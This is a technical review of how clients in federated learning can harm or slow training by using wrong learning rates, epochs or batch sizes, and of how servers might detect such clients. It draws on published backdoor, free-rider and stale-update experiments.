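The DarkFed model's accuracy averaged 10.0% over 1,000 rounds, which means it never recovered after the attackers left. Its parameters had probably stopped being finite numbers, so the operator would have to restore a saved copy. The attackers' learning rates were not extreme. For honest rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the paper lists twice the honest rate as the greedy choice for DarkFed. When the attackers instead searched for a good combination of all settings, accuracy stayed at 84.3% under DarkFed but still fell to 11.6% under FCBA.

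### Whether an attacker would choose such a rate

Lachnit and Karame argue that no rational adversary would use a learning rate that wrecks the model, because this would also destroy the backdoor. A visible drop in accuracy might also alert the operator.

The paper sets aside the results in which the model collapsed, because it considers causing collapse irrational. That argument is sound for an attacker who knows what a given learning rate will do. But the greedy attacker destroyed two of the four models while looking for the strongest backdoor, so a rational attacker with limited knowledge can cause collapse by mistake. Collapse is also the goal of an attacker who wants to stop training, which makes these results the most important ones here.

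An operator will notice a model at 10% accuracy but cannot tell from the accuracy which client caused the problem. An attacker who preferred a long, unexplained delay would have to avoid making the model collapse, and no experiment has measured how much delay is possible without a collapse.

The same reasoning explains why the large literature on backdoors contains so little about high learning rates. For their survey, Lachnit and Karame started with 182 papers from leading conferences between 2019 and 2024. They kept the 15 that proposed a backdoor attack on a classification task in ordinary synchronous federated learning and had public code. They recorded the settings for CIFAR-10 where possible, and used those in the code when they differed from those in the paper.

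According to their table, malicious and honest clients had the same learning rate during the attack in eight of the 15 papers. In five, the malicious rate was lower, by a factor of 2 to 20. The other two, Chameleon and Neurotoxin, set a fixed malicious rate against an honest rate that rose and then fell over the rounds. None of the other 13 papers gave attackers a higher rate than honest clients. Because the experiments hardly tested a raised learning rate, they give little support for concluding that a changed rate rarely harms the main task.

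The settings of honest clients also varied between papers. Most papers used a momentum of 0.9 and two local epochs, but learning rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 even among papers that kept the rate constant. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, also found severe inconsistencies in how studies set up their evaluations.

### Why a higher honest rate does not protect convergence

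When Lachnit and Karame raised the honest clients' starting learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5, the highest backdoor accuracy across the tested malicious rates fell by 52 percentage points for Chameleon, 41 for DarkFed, 32 for FCBA and 4 for A3FL. Backdoor accuracy is the share of inputs carrying the attacker's trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants. They give two reasons for the drop: larger honest updates outweigh the malicious ones, and a higher learning rate leads the network to learn more general features, which leaves less room for a backdoor.

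More local work by honest clients had a similar effect. Raising their local epochs from 2 to 20 lowered the highest backdoor accuracy by 13 to 62 points, depending on the attack. *DROP* supports this with separate experiments, in which few local epochs and large batches made backdoors easier to plant.

Backdoor accuracy is a poor guide to convergence, because a destroyed model has no working backdoor either. A low figure is therefore little evidence that the same honest settings would work against clients that try to stop training. In the greedy test, DarkFed's backdoor accuracy was 0.2%, which would count as a successful defence if judged by the backdoor alone, but ordinary accuracy was 11.4%.

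The mechanism does not apply here either, because honest clients can outweigh or overwrite a malicious update of moderate size, but not one that has grown exponentially. A higher learning rate for honest clients may even shrink the safety margin, as it does in the quadratic example.

The measurements are consistent with this concern but do not prove it. DarkFed's collapse occurred at honest rates of 0.1 and above, and the paper reports no collapse at 0.05. But the malicious rate was a multiple of the honest one, so raising the honest rate raised both. Testing the safety margin would require changing the honest rate while holding the malicious rate fixed.

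Raising honest clients' learning rate or momentum can also directly reduce ordinary accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, raising their learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by up to 20.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, raising their momentum from 0.8 to 0.99, which also lengthens the steps, lowered accuracy by up to 24.8 points.

The original A3FL code sharply reduced honest clients' learning rate when the attack began. Lachnit and Karame saw the same trade-off when they replaced this schedule with a constant rate of 0.02. Backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

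When nobody attacks, training takes fewer rounds under the recommended honest settings. ResNet20 reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds, compared with 247 under the common settings. But each round has ten passes through the data instead of two, so the clients make 1,640 passes in total rather than 494. An operator may accept the extra computation for protection against backdoors, but there is no evidence that it also protects against a client that stops training.

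### When every client has different settings

Lachnit and Karame also gave each client its own learning rate, momentum, weight decay, number of local epochs and batch size, all drawn at random before training. They tested this with A3FL and Chameleon, each under FedAvg and two robust aggregation rules, Bulyan and FoolsGold. In four of the six cases, the model failed to converge, with average accuracy no higher than 25%.

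The paper attributes the failures to updates that differed too much from one another. A few clients with destructive settings could also have caused them. If five of 100 clients drew a setting that ruins the global model, about 40% of rounds would include at least one of them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not isolate the effect of a manipulated client, because every client's settings varied and a backdoor attack was running at the same time. The practical lesson is that an operator should not let clients choose their own settings freely, even if all of them are honest.

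### How the results compare with the calculation

The wildlife experiment closely matches the quadratic model's pattern of little effect followed by sudden failure. The cause may differ, however, because these clients used Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam's long steps may have pushed the network into giving every image the same scores, which also produces an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Loss values and update norms would help distinguish this from numerical overflow, but the paper does not report them.

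The CIFAR-10 results are less clear-cut. Accuracy collapsed at high multiples, as predicted, but it also declined gradually as the malicious rate rose. The decline was larger when Lachnit and Karame kept learning rates constant over the rounds. By round 1,000, the usual schedule had cut the rates to 37% of their starting values, so constant rates were about 2.7 times as high during the attack. A gradual loss is plausible with non-IID data and small batches, since a higher rate increases both the client's influence and the noise in its update. Planting the backdoor may also have contributed to the loss.

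Neither study tested the most important prediction about slowed convergence, that long delays occur only near the point of divergence. In the example with ten clients, they occur only when the manipulated client's rate is within about 5% of that point. A test that doubles the rate at each step, or even raises it by a quarter, would probably skip this range and show only little delay or divergence. The absence of long delays in the published results is therefore weak evidence that they cannot happen.

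### A learning rate set too low

A client with far too low a rate resembles a free-rider, so it should delay training only slightly.

DarkFed's original settings come close to testing a lower learning rate, since they give malicious clients a rate of 0.005 while honest clients use 0.1. Under these settings and plain FedAvg, Lachnit and Karame measured an average accuracy of 84.2% during the attack and 85.1% after it. The difference is only about one percentage point, even though the malicious clients also used substitute data and carried out a backdoor attack. The test began near convergence, so it does not measure any delay early in training.

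*Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021) compared learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in a federation with one malicious client. That client's updates deviated from normal at all three rates, but the size of the deviation depended on the rate, because a lower rate limits how much an update can change the model.

The greater risk from a low rate is that the global model fails to learn what is found only in that client's data. Huang and colleagues measured a similar effect in a separate weed-recognition experiment, in which three pasture sites dropped out at random. When the site with the most data took part in only a quarter of the rounds, accuracy fell by less than 15%. For either of the smaller sites, the loss was under 5%. A client with a tiny learning rate differs slightly from an absent one, because it still returns the old model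 and keeps its weight in the average. An operator can still estimate the harm by training without the client and measuring how much worse the model performs.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No later study appears to have repeated the wildlife experiment on a larger federation or with another optimiser. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025), which proposes a defence for mobile networks, reports consistently high accuracy at local learning rates from 0.01 to 0.20. It presents this as a check of how sensitive the defence is to the clients' training settings, and apparently changed the rate for all clients together. The result helps an operator choose a common rate but does not show what happens when one client uses a different one.

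Research on faulty clients has mostly simulated faults other than a wrong learning rate. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) tests clients that add random noise to their models, reverse the sign of their updates or upload random weights. The random weights represent technical failures such as a broken data pipeline. All three faults replace or distort the result of training, whereas a wrong learning rate still produces an update from real gradients. A defence that handles these faults may also handle a wrong learning rate, but operators should test this separately.

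## Changed local epochs and batch size

A wrong number of local epochs or a wrong batch size usually does less damage than a wrong learning rate, because it mainly changes how many steps a client takes, not how far it moves at each step. Too many steps give one client's data too much influence on the global model, and too few leave that data largely unused. Extra steps also take time, which delays training when the federation waits for its slowest client.

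### How extra epochs pull the model towards one client

At the start of a round, every client has the same model. The weighted average of the clients' first gradients approximates the gradient of the overall loss, so the first step moves the global model in the right direction. By the second step, each client's model has moved a little towards the optimum for its own data, and the client calculates the next gradient from there. With more steps, the model moves further towards that optimum and away from the one that would suit all clients. Researchers call this client drift.

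When all clients do the same amount of work, their drifts partly cancel in the average. A client that trains for much longer drifts further than the others and pulls the global model part of the way with it, which causes the objective inconsistency calculated earlier. Wang and colleagues simulated this with 30 clients that had quadratic losses and different optima. The clients took 1 to 96 steps per round, with an average of 30. FedAvg failed to reach the true optimum, whether each client's number of steps stayed fixed or varied randomly between rounds.

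Some methods designed to counteract drift can handle unequal local work worse than FedAvg. VRLSGD, which uses information from other clients to correct each local step, assumes that all clients take the same number of steps. In the same simulation, it diverged when the number of steps varied at random. Operators should test such methods with unequal local work before relying on them.

A client drifts towards a separate optimum only if its data differ from the other clients' data. If all clients' data are alike, extra epochs tend to speed up training, as in the quadratic example.

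### Why extra epochs reach a limit

In the quadratic model with $\eta L$ below 1, each step brings the client closer to its own optimum, so its update is never longer than its starting distance from that optimum, however many epochs it runs. This limit no longer holds when $\eta L$ is above 2.

In the example with ten clients, $\eta L = 0.1$ and ten local steps, an honest client covers 65% of the distance to its optimum in a round. A manipulated client can cover at most 100%, which would raise its share of the total pull from 10% to 15%. The limit on this share is much higher if honest clients make little progress per round. At $\eta L = 0.001$, they cover only 1% of the distance, and the manipulated client's share could approach 92%. Reaching 91% would take about 240 times the honest number of epochs, so a client that normally trains for a minute would need about four hours.

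This protection fails if the learning rate is also too high. At $\eta L = 2.1$, ten steps per round only slowed the ten-client example from 7 rounds to 13, but with 50 steps the client multiplies its error by 117 each round and training diverges.

Neural networks follow this pattern only roughly. A network that already classifies all its training examples correctly can often reduce its loss further by enlarging its parameters, so its update may keep growing slowly. As mentioned earlier, very long local training could make a model trained on Shakespeare's text diverge. By contrast, Lachnit and Karame found that additional malicious epochs strengthened a backdoor less and less in a small model. However, they warn that momentum could lead to divergence if one client has far more data than the rest and so takes far more steps.

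### Experiments with unequal local work

The best measurements come from honest clients with different amounts of data. Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among 16 clients and trained VGG-11, an image-recognition network, for 100 rounds. In one set of runs, every client trained for two epochs per round, or 16 to 408 steps depending on how much data it had. In another, each client trained for a random two to five epochs per round, or up to 1,020 steps. The table compares the accuracy, averaged over three runs, of FedAvg and FedNova, which corrects for unequal numbers of steps.

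| Local epochs | Client optimiser | FedAvg | FedNova |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain gradient descent | 60.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | With momentum | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| 2 to 5, random | Plain gradient descent | 64.2% | 73.2% |
| 2 to 5, random | With momentum | 70.4% | 77.1% |

So correcting for the unequal numbers of steps gained 6 to 9 percentage points. This is only an indirect estimate of the harm, because in no run did all clients take the same number of steps. FedAvg did better with two to five epochs than with two, so extra work was not harmful in itself. FedProx, a common remedy for drift that penalises local models for moving away from the global one, reached 60.4% and 63.7%, slightly less than plain FedAvg.

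In these runs, the client with the most data had about 25 times as much as the one with the least, so it should have had about 25 times the influence. But each client trained for two epochs, so the larger client also took about 25 times as many steps. By the formula for small steps, its influence was therefore about 650 times as large.

Horvath and colleagues found much smaller differences when they varied only the number of epochs. They gave every client the same amount of CIFAR-100 data (photographs in 100 classes), and each client ran a random number of epochs between two and five. After 1,000 rounds with 16 clients each, FedAvg reached 50.3% accuracy, and FedShuffle, their method for correcting unequal work, reached 51.1%. Adding momentum raised these figures to 63.0% and 64.5%.

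The results on Shakespeare were very different. All clients ran two epochs, but the amount of text per client varied widely, and FedAvg reached 48.6% compared with 59.6% for FedShuffle. Part of that gap may arise because FedShuffle also changes how the server weights the clients. FedNova reached only 43.3%, so correcting for the number of steps does not always help.

Giving every client the same number of steps did not help on Shakespeare either. When all clients in a round took only as many steps as the one with the least data, accuracy fell to 35.8%, as most clients left much of their text unused. When all clients took the average number of steps, accuracy was 37.0%. Horvath and colleagues suggest that clients with little text went over it too often. An operator who fixes the number of steps to rule out manipulation may therefore reduce accuracy more than the manipulation would have.

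The same mechanism applies to an attack, but the percentages can't be used to estimate an attack's effect. The clients with the most steps in the CIFAR-10 runs also had the most data, so much of their influence was legitimate. An attacker can multiply the epochs of a client with little or unusual data, where the distortion would be worse. But only one client's step count would be wrong, whereas all 16 clients in those runs took different numbers of steps. The CIFAR-100 experiment isolates the effect of the number of epochs better, but each client drew a new number every round, so none had the lasting advantage that an attacker could get by keeping the number high.

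The backdoor experiments by Lachnit and Karame are the closest tests with actual attackers. They found changes of less than three points for three of the attacks, as reported earlier, but accuracy under FCBA, which enlarges its updates, varied by up to 6.3 points as honest clients ran more epochs. The evidence suggests that extra epochs alone are more likely to reduce accuracy by a few points than to stop training, although nobody appears to have tested extreme numbers of epochs on a single client.

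### Too little local work

A client whose number of local epochs is set to zero uploads the global model unchanged, as a free-rider does. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the idea of free-rider attacks and described two motives: the client has no data it can or wants to use, or it wants to save computing power. A manipulated client has data, and the attacker wants to harm the model rather than obtain it, but the effect on the average is the same.

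A client that takes a single step per round contributes hardly more than one that takes none. In the quadratic example, training needs 8 rounds instead of 7 if one of the ten clients puts all its data into one batch and takes one step per round instead of ten. It also needs 8 rounds if that client does nothing.

Fraboni and colleagues prove that free-riders do not change the average outcome of training, assuming that FedAvg converges with the honest clients alone. They also assume that each client's loss is quadratic near its minimum and that the noise from random batches has constant variance. Individual runs still vary around the average, and the bound on this variation rises with the amount of data the free-riders claim to have. The variation fades if the noise fades as training proceeds.

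They tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare. Five honest clients trained together with one, five or 45 free-riders. Each free-rider claimed an average amount of data, so together they had about 15%, 50% or 90% of the total weight. On Shakespeare, final accuracy stayed within the range of 30 runs with only the honest clients, each from a different starting point.

The delay was clearer in the loss than in the accuracy, because the model reached its final accuracy long before the loss stopped falling. The loss fell slightly more slowly when free-riders had half the weight, and when they had 90% it did not reach its optimum in any reasonable number of rounds. The formula from the quadratic model, $1/(1-p)$, gives at most twice the normal number of rounds in the first case and at most ten times in the second. An operator who wants to notice idle clients should therefore track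 the loss as well as the accuracy.

These experiments measure only how idle clients dilute the others' progress. Fraboni and colleagues added free-riders to the same five honest clients, so the federation never lost any data. When an attacker makes a working client idle, the model also loses what it would have learned from that client's data.

How much an idle client matters depends on what data the other clients have. If ten hospitals see similar patients, nine of them provide nearly the same information as all ten, and the model ends up almost as good. But if only the idle hospital has cases of a certain disease, the model cannot learn to recognise it from the other clients' gradients, even with more rounds. With ten equally common classes, a model that never learns one of them cannot exceed 90% accuracy.

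If only 1% of the test cases have the disease, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point even if the model misses all of them. Operators should therefore compare accuracy class by class when they test how much worse the model performs without a given client.

For such rare data, one step per round is better than none. In the quadratic example, a client that takes one step rather than ten keeps 1% to 2% of the total pull, depending on the curvature, instead of its proper 10%. The model may still learn something from that client's data, but gives it far too little weight.

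### Changing one client's batch size

No published experiment appears to have changed one client's batch size while keeping everything else fixed. The effect must be inferred from the formulas and from experiments in which all clients, or all malicious clients, changed their batch size together.

A smaller batch gives the client more steps if it runs a fixed number of epochs. If the number of steps is fixed instead, a smaller batch only makes each step noisier, because the step uses fewer examples. The next table extends the earlier example of one client among ten, each with 640 examples, to both cases. The honest clients use batches of 64 for one epoch. The third and fourth columns give the client's share of the total pull. The last two give the variance of its model after a round, compared with an honest client's, at $\eta L = 0.1$.

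| Batch size | Steps in one epoch | Share when steps are small | Share at $\eta L = 0.1$ | Noise with one epoch | Noise with ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 88% | 15% | 73 times | 64 times |
| 8 | 80 | 47% | 15% | 9 times | 8 times |
| 64 (honest) | 10 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 640 | 1 | 1% | 2% | none | none |

If the number of epochs is fixed, a tiny batch size has the same effect as many extra epochs, plus more noise, while a huge batch size makes the client almost a free-rider.

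If the number of steps is fixed at ten, the client's share stays at 10% whatever its batch size. A batch of 1 raises the global model's variance to about 7.3 times its normal level. In a federation of 100 clients, the same change raises it only 1.6-fold, because the client's noise is averaged with more updates. With a batch of 1, the client also uses only 10 of its 640 examples in each round. A batch of 640 removes the noise, but the client processes ten times as many examples as an honest one and may finish late.

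If clients have similar amounts of data, the operator should therefore specify the number of local steps rather than epochs, so that a client cannot gain influence by changing only its batch size. *DYNAMITE* (2023), which gives each client its own batch size, also sets the number of local updates separately. The results on Shakespeare suggest that specifying steps is a poor choice when amounts of data differ widely.

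These calculations leave out some features of real networks, such as batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance within each batch. Very small batches give unreliable estimates of the mean and variance, which could add to the damage.

Experiments that change the batch size of all clients confirm that very small and very large batches are both harmful. In *Collaborative Batch Size Optimization for Federated Learning*, Geimer, Panner Selvam and Fiz Pontiveros (2025) trained ten clients with similar data for one local epoch per round. They used the Adam optimiser with the same initial learning rate for every batch size, and ran 25 rounds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 20 on CIFAR-10.

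| Batch size | MNIST accuracy | MNIST training time | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.8% | 5,363 s | 67.4% | 2,879 s |
| 16 | 94.0% | 1,530 s | 74.0% | 1,083 s |
| 64 | 91.2% | 559 s | 70.6% | 607 s |
| 256 | 83.2% | 342 s | 64.7% | 494 s |

On CIFAR-10, an average client took about 1,250 steps per round with batches of 4 but only about 20 with batches of 256. The lower accuracy at 256 is probably due to the small number of steps in a short run. The lower accuracy at 4 is probably due to noise, since the learning rate did not fall with the batch size. *FNBench* (2025), a benchmark of federated learning with wrong labels, also found that a batch size of 32 mostly gave better results than 64 or 128 when the number of rounds was limited.

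*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) tested batch sizes from 16 to 256 and likewise found that large batches slow learning. The slowdown did not clearly depend on how much the clients' data differed. This is consistent with the calculation for a single manipulated client. When every client changes its batch size in the same way, none gains influence over the others, so differences in their data matter less.

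The harm from a bad batch size can also depend on the other clients in the round. *Federated Learning in Multi-Center Critical Care Research* (2022) studied federations of hospitals with between 5 and 5,000 patient records. When a batch size suited small hospitals badly, large hospitals in the same round compensated for it. The harm was greater when the server happened to pick only small hospitals. A manipulated client is likewise more dangerous in rounds with few other clients or little other data.

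The only measurements with attackers come from Lachnit and Karame. In their batch-size tests, accuracy collapsed only with FCBA. They attribute the collapse to small batches, which led the malicious clients to overfit their own data, and to the attack, which enlarged the resulting updates. Accuracy rose by up to 71 percentage points when honest clients used smaller batches too. This suggests that the difference in batch size between honest and malicious clients mattered as well as the malicious batch size itself, but accuracy might not have collapsed without the enlarged updates.

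A batch that is too large for a client's memory can stop its training. Geimer and colleagues propose that clients try different batch sizes in the first rounds and that the server then adopt one that all of them can handle. This avoids crashes, but it lets one faulty client lower the batch size for everyone. Training on MNIST took almost 16 times as long with batches of 4 as with batches of 256, so an operator who uses such a search should set a minimum batch size.

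### Late updates

In synchronous training, the server waits for all selected clients before it averages their updates, so a round lasts as long as its slowest client takes. Suppose ten clients each need 60 seconds per round and one starts running ten times as many epochs. Every round then takes 600 seconds, and 100 rounds take 1,000 minutes instead of 100. The number of rounds needed to reach the target may barely change, so an operator should also record how long each client takes per round.

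Unlike the other effects of a changed setting, this delay does not shrink as the federation grows. One phone among 500 has little influence on the average, but if the server sets no deadline, it has to wait just as long for that phone as it would for one hospital among five.

With a deadline of 90 seconds, 100 rounds take at most 150 minutes. The server ignores the late client's update, so the model loses that client's data, as it would if the client were idle. However, the server now averages only the other nine updates, without an unchanged model from the tenth client to dilute them. Once the operator notices that the same client misses every deadline, excluding it restores the original 100 minutes.

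Deadlines also exclude honest clients with slow hardware, whose data may differ from everyone else's. The server can instead accept whatever work a client has finished when time runs out, and Horvath and colleagues describe how to rescale such partial updates. In the example, the manipulated client would have done 1.5 times the normal number of steps after 90 seconds, which gives it at most 14% of the influence instead of 10%. A faster client would complete more steps in the same time, so this limit would be higher.

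*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) measured how stalled clients affect training on a 5G test network with three clients. Radio interference, not changed settings, stalled the clients, but in both cases the server receives an update late. Affected rounds took 243 seconds on average instead of 44 with a convolutional network (a type often used for images), and 195 seconds instead of 26 with a recurrent network (a type often used for text and other sequences).

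Total training time rose by 152% and 157%, although only some of the rounds were affected. Round times returned to normal as soon as the interference stopped. The convolutional network's final accuracy was almost unchanged (89.4%, against 89.2% without interference), while the recurrent network's was 90.5%, against 91.8%. In synchronous training, a stall therefore mainly lengthens training. A client delayed by extra epochs could also cause drift.

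In asynchronous training, the server changes the global model whenever an update arrives, and the client that sent it continues with the latest version. A late client therefore does not delay the others, but its update is stale, meaning it was calculated from an old version of the global model. In the example, the other nine clients deliver 90 updates during the ten minutes that the manipulated client needs for one.

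A stale update can undo progress even if it would have been useful when the client started. Suppose the global model's error was 1 when the client received it, and the other clients have since reduced the error to 0.01. The client has trained long enough to reach the optimum, so its update is −1. If the server adds a tenth of that update, the model overshoots the optimum and its error becomes −0.09, nine times as large as before. Later updates can correct this, but the next stale one causes another setback.

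Shuvo and colleagues also measured this effect. A first short disturbance raised the convolutional network's test loss to about 4, but the loss recovered within a few updates. Continuous interference later made the loss 6.66 higher than in the undisturbed run.

With the recurrent network, the interference affected updates 39 to 45, but the loss kept rising for about 15 more updates before it recovered. The final loss was 0.16 higher than in the undisturbed run, while accuracy was almost the same, at 62.6% compared with 62.8%. With only three clients, each update has a large effect, so one stale client would probably do less damage in a larger federation.

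An operator of asynchronous training can record the age of each update and reject or give less weight to those above a certain age. Like a deadline, this protects the global model but loses some or all of what it could have learned from the late client's data.

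## Detecting a client that trained with the wrong settings

A server that receives each client's update separately can calculate the update's norm, compare its direction with those of other updates, test the client's model on the server's own examples and record the upload time, all without seeing the client's data. It can also track these signals over the rounds. The table shows how each wrong setting should affect them, judging by the calculations above. It assumes a fixed number of local epochs, so changing the batch size also changes the number of steps.

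| Wrong setting | Update norm | Direction | Loss on the server's test set | Upload time | Trend over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high but stable | Longer | Leans towards the client's own data | Lower if its data are typical, higher if not | Unchanged | Stays longer than before |
| Learning rate above the stability limit | Far longer, up to overflow | Follows the steepest directions, often away from the optimum | Very high or not a number | Unchanged | Sudden jump |
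| Learning rate too low | Shorter | Close to the client's first gradient | Close to the global model's | Unchanged | Stays shorter |
| Too many epochs | Longer, up to a limit | Leans towards the client's own data | Lower if its data are typical, higher if not | Later | Stays longer |
| Too few epochs | Shorter | Close to the client's first gradients | Close to the global model's | Earlier | Stays shorter |
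| Batch too small | Longer | Leans towards the client's own data, with more noise | As with too many epochs, but noisier | Usually later | Varies more |
| Batch too large | Shorter | Close to the client's first gradient | Close to the global model's | Usually earlier | Stays shorter and steadier |

Only a learning rate above the stability limit leaves an unmistakable sign of wrong settings, because the effects of the other settings could also have harmless causes.

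### Causes that look alike

In the quadratic example with ten local steps and $\eta L = 0.1$, an honest client covers 65% of the distance to its optimum in a round. A client covers 89% with twice the learning rate and 88% with twice the epochs, so its update is 1.37 or 1.35 times the normal length. These lengths are too similar for the server to tell which setting changed. The upload time can help, because doubling the epochs roughly doubles the training time, while raising the learning rate adds none.

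Short updates have even more possible causes. Halving the learning rate shortens the update to 0.62 times its normal length, and halving the epochs shortens it to 0.63 times. An honest client sends an equally short update if it starts the round 38% closer to its optimum, which happens when its data resemble the federation's average or when training has nearly converged.

The loss that a client reports on its own data can distinguish a nearly converged client from one whose learning rate is too low. The former starts the round with a low loss, whereas the latter may start with a high loss and end with almost the same one. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) proposes flagging clients whose reported loss changes abnormally after a warm-up phase. In its experiment, the malicious client falsified the reported loss, which produced abrupt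 spikes. In the threat model considered here, a client with manipulated settings reports its real loss, so the experiment does not show whether the method would detect a wrong learning rate.

Unusual data can change both the direction and the length of an update. Suppose ten equal clients all use the correct settings, and nine share an optimum while the tenth has a different one. Once training has settled, the tenth client's update is nine times as long as each of the others and points the opposite way. A hospital that treats an unusual group of patients could send updates like this in every round.

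### Setting a threshold

An operator has to decide how far a client may differ from the others before it counts as suspicious. A common rule flags any client whose value is more than three or four standard deviations from the mean, with both calculated from all clients' values in that round. In a small federation, this rule can be impossible to trigger because the suspect's own value raises both the mean and the standard deviation.

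The extreme case shows why. If $n - 1$ clients have the value 0 and one has the value $x$, the mean is $x/n$ and the sample standard deviation is $x/\sqrt{n}$. The suspect's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is therefore

$$\frac{x - x/n}{x/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The value $x$ cancels out, so a larger deviation does not put the client more standard deviations from the mean. No client can be more than 1.79 standard deviations away when there are five clients, or 2.85 when there are ten. A rule with a threshold of three standard deviations therefore needs at least 11 clients before it can flag anyone, and a threshold of four needs at least 18.

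The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) avoid the problem because a single extreme value hardly affects either. To find the MAD, the server calculates how far each client's value is from the median, then takes the median of those distances.

Suppose nine honest clients have update norms of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 1.00, 1.02, 1.03, 1.06 and 1.08, and the tenth client has a norm of 100. The mean is 10.9 and the standard deviation is 31.3, so the tenth client lies only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. The median is 1.01 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.045, so the same client lies about 2,200 MADs from the median. The honest client furthest from the median, at 0.90, lies 2.4 MADs away.

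The second rule also works for a moderate change. If the tenth client doubles its learning rate and sends an update of length 1.37, the update lies 2.6 standard deviations from the mean but 8 MADs from the median. A threshold of five MADs would flag it, but a threshold of three standard deviations would not. For normally distributed values, five MADs correspond to about 3.4 standard deviations. With only ten clients, the MAD is a rough estimate, so false alarms will be more frequent than expected from a threshold of 3.4 standard deviations.

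No threshold can separate manipulated clients from honest ones if the honest clients differ too much. If the honest norms in the example were spread five times as widely, they would range from 0.5 to 1.4, and the client with the doubled learning rate would no longer have the longest update. The median is also reliable only while manipulated clients are a minority. If more than half of the values are identical, the MAD is zero, so software usually adds a small constant to it.

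### Following each client over the rounds

Comparing a client with its own past avoids some of the differences between clients. Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, proposed a defence called attestedFL, which applies three tests of this kind. The server averages only the models of clients that pass all of them:

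1. After a warm-up period, the server records each client's update norm and calculates how quickly it is changing, with more weight on recent rounds. An honest client's norm should fall towards a small, stable value.
2. The server takes the output layer of the client's model in successive rounds and calculates the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An honest client's values should rise as training advances.
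3. The server measures the model's error on a small validation set and rejects the client if its error grows over time. An error that merely stops improving is acceptable.

The first test uses a four-deviation bound, but the limit of $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ does not apply to it directly, because the server compares each client's rate of change with the mean and standard deviation of the clients' update norms. The obvious repair is to use the mean and standard deviation of the rates instead, but the limit would then apply, and the test could never single out one client among ten. The paper also contradicts itself about the bound. Its text excludes clients whose rate falls below the mean minus four standard deviations, while its equation accepts only those clients. Anyone who implements the test has to resolve this contradiction first.

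Al Mallah and colleagues tried attestedFL against attackers that sent invented updates, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and smartphone travel data from ten people in Montréal. On the travel data, each of attestedFL's three tests alone raised the global model's accuracy by an average of 41% to 45% compared with the undefended model, and all three together raised it by 50%. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, but it reports that honest clients' cosine similarities lay between 0.95 and 1, while an attacker's were scattered between 0 and 1.

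The paper's threat model includes attackers who control hyperparameters, but its experiments do not test changed settings. The three tests are designed to detect clients that are not training. A client with manipulated settings does train, so one with twice the normal learning rate would probably pass all three. In an additional backdoor experiment, where the attackers also trained, the first test raised accuracy by only 1%.

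Detection can also start too early. In *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*, Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021) ran the validation test with ten clients on handwritten digits. Some clients sent random values throughout training. After 58 rounds, the global model's accuracy was 0.75 without the defence, 0.72 when the defence began immediately, 0.82 when it began after ten rounds and 0.78 when it began after 40.

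A warm-up of about ten rounds therefore seems sensible for subtle tests, but not for crude ones. In the wildlife experiment, a learning rate that was far too high kept the global model from ever learning anything. From the first round, a server should reject updates containing non-finite values and hold back any update hundreds of times longer than the rest.

### Looking for signs of training

Several detectors target free-riders, which slow training by diluting the honest clients' progress. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) turns privacy attacks into tests of whether a client has trained. Two of its four tests use "canaries", 100 labelled examples that the server sends out each round and that clients must train on along with their own data.

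In the canary-loss test, the server measures the loss of each client's model on the canaries. A client that did not train on them should have an unusual loss. In the canary-gradient test, the server measures how closely the client's update aligns with the gradients of the canaries and with those of similar examples that the client never received. If a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of alignment scores, the server flags the client.

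The other two tests estimate the mix of classes in a client's data from its update to the last layer. The consistency test compares this estimate with the previous round's, since an honest client's data should not change much. The diversity test checks whether a blend of the federation's average mix and an even mix can reproduce the estimate, since such a blend fits a free-rider's update better than an honest client's.

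The main experiment had eight clients, which each held 4,000 images and trained for one local epoch per round. One client was a free-rider that imitated the statistics of honest updates. The table gives the F1 scores on CIFAR-10. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged clients that are free-riders, with recall, the share of free-riders that the test flags.

| Test | Similar data | Moderately different data | Very different data |
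|---|---|---|---|
| Canary loss | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Canary gradients | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Diversity | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Update norm alone | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The update norm alone did about as well as the more elaborate tests, and when the clients' data differed strongly, only the diversity test beat it. The diversity test did much better on CIFAR-100, where it scored at least 0.98 at all three levels.

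These scores come from federations that contained a free-rider and would not hold in a federation without one. Except in the canary-gradient test, the server flags clients that are more than one standard deviation from the mean. The squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations, average about 1 in every round, so this rule will almost always flag somebody even if everyone is honest. A free-rider inflates the standard deviation and brings the honest clients below the threshold, which hides these false positives.

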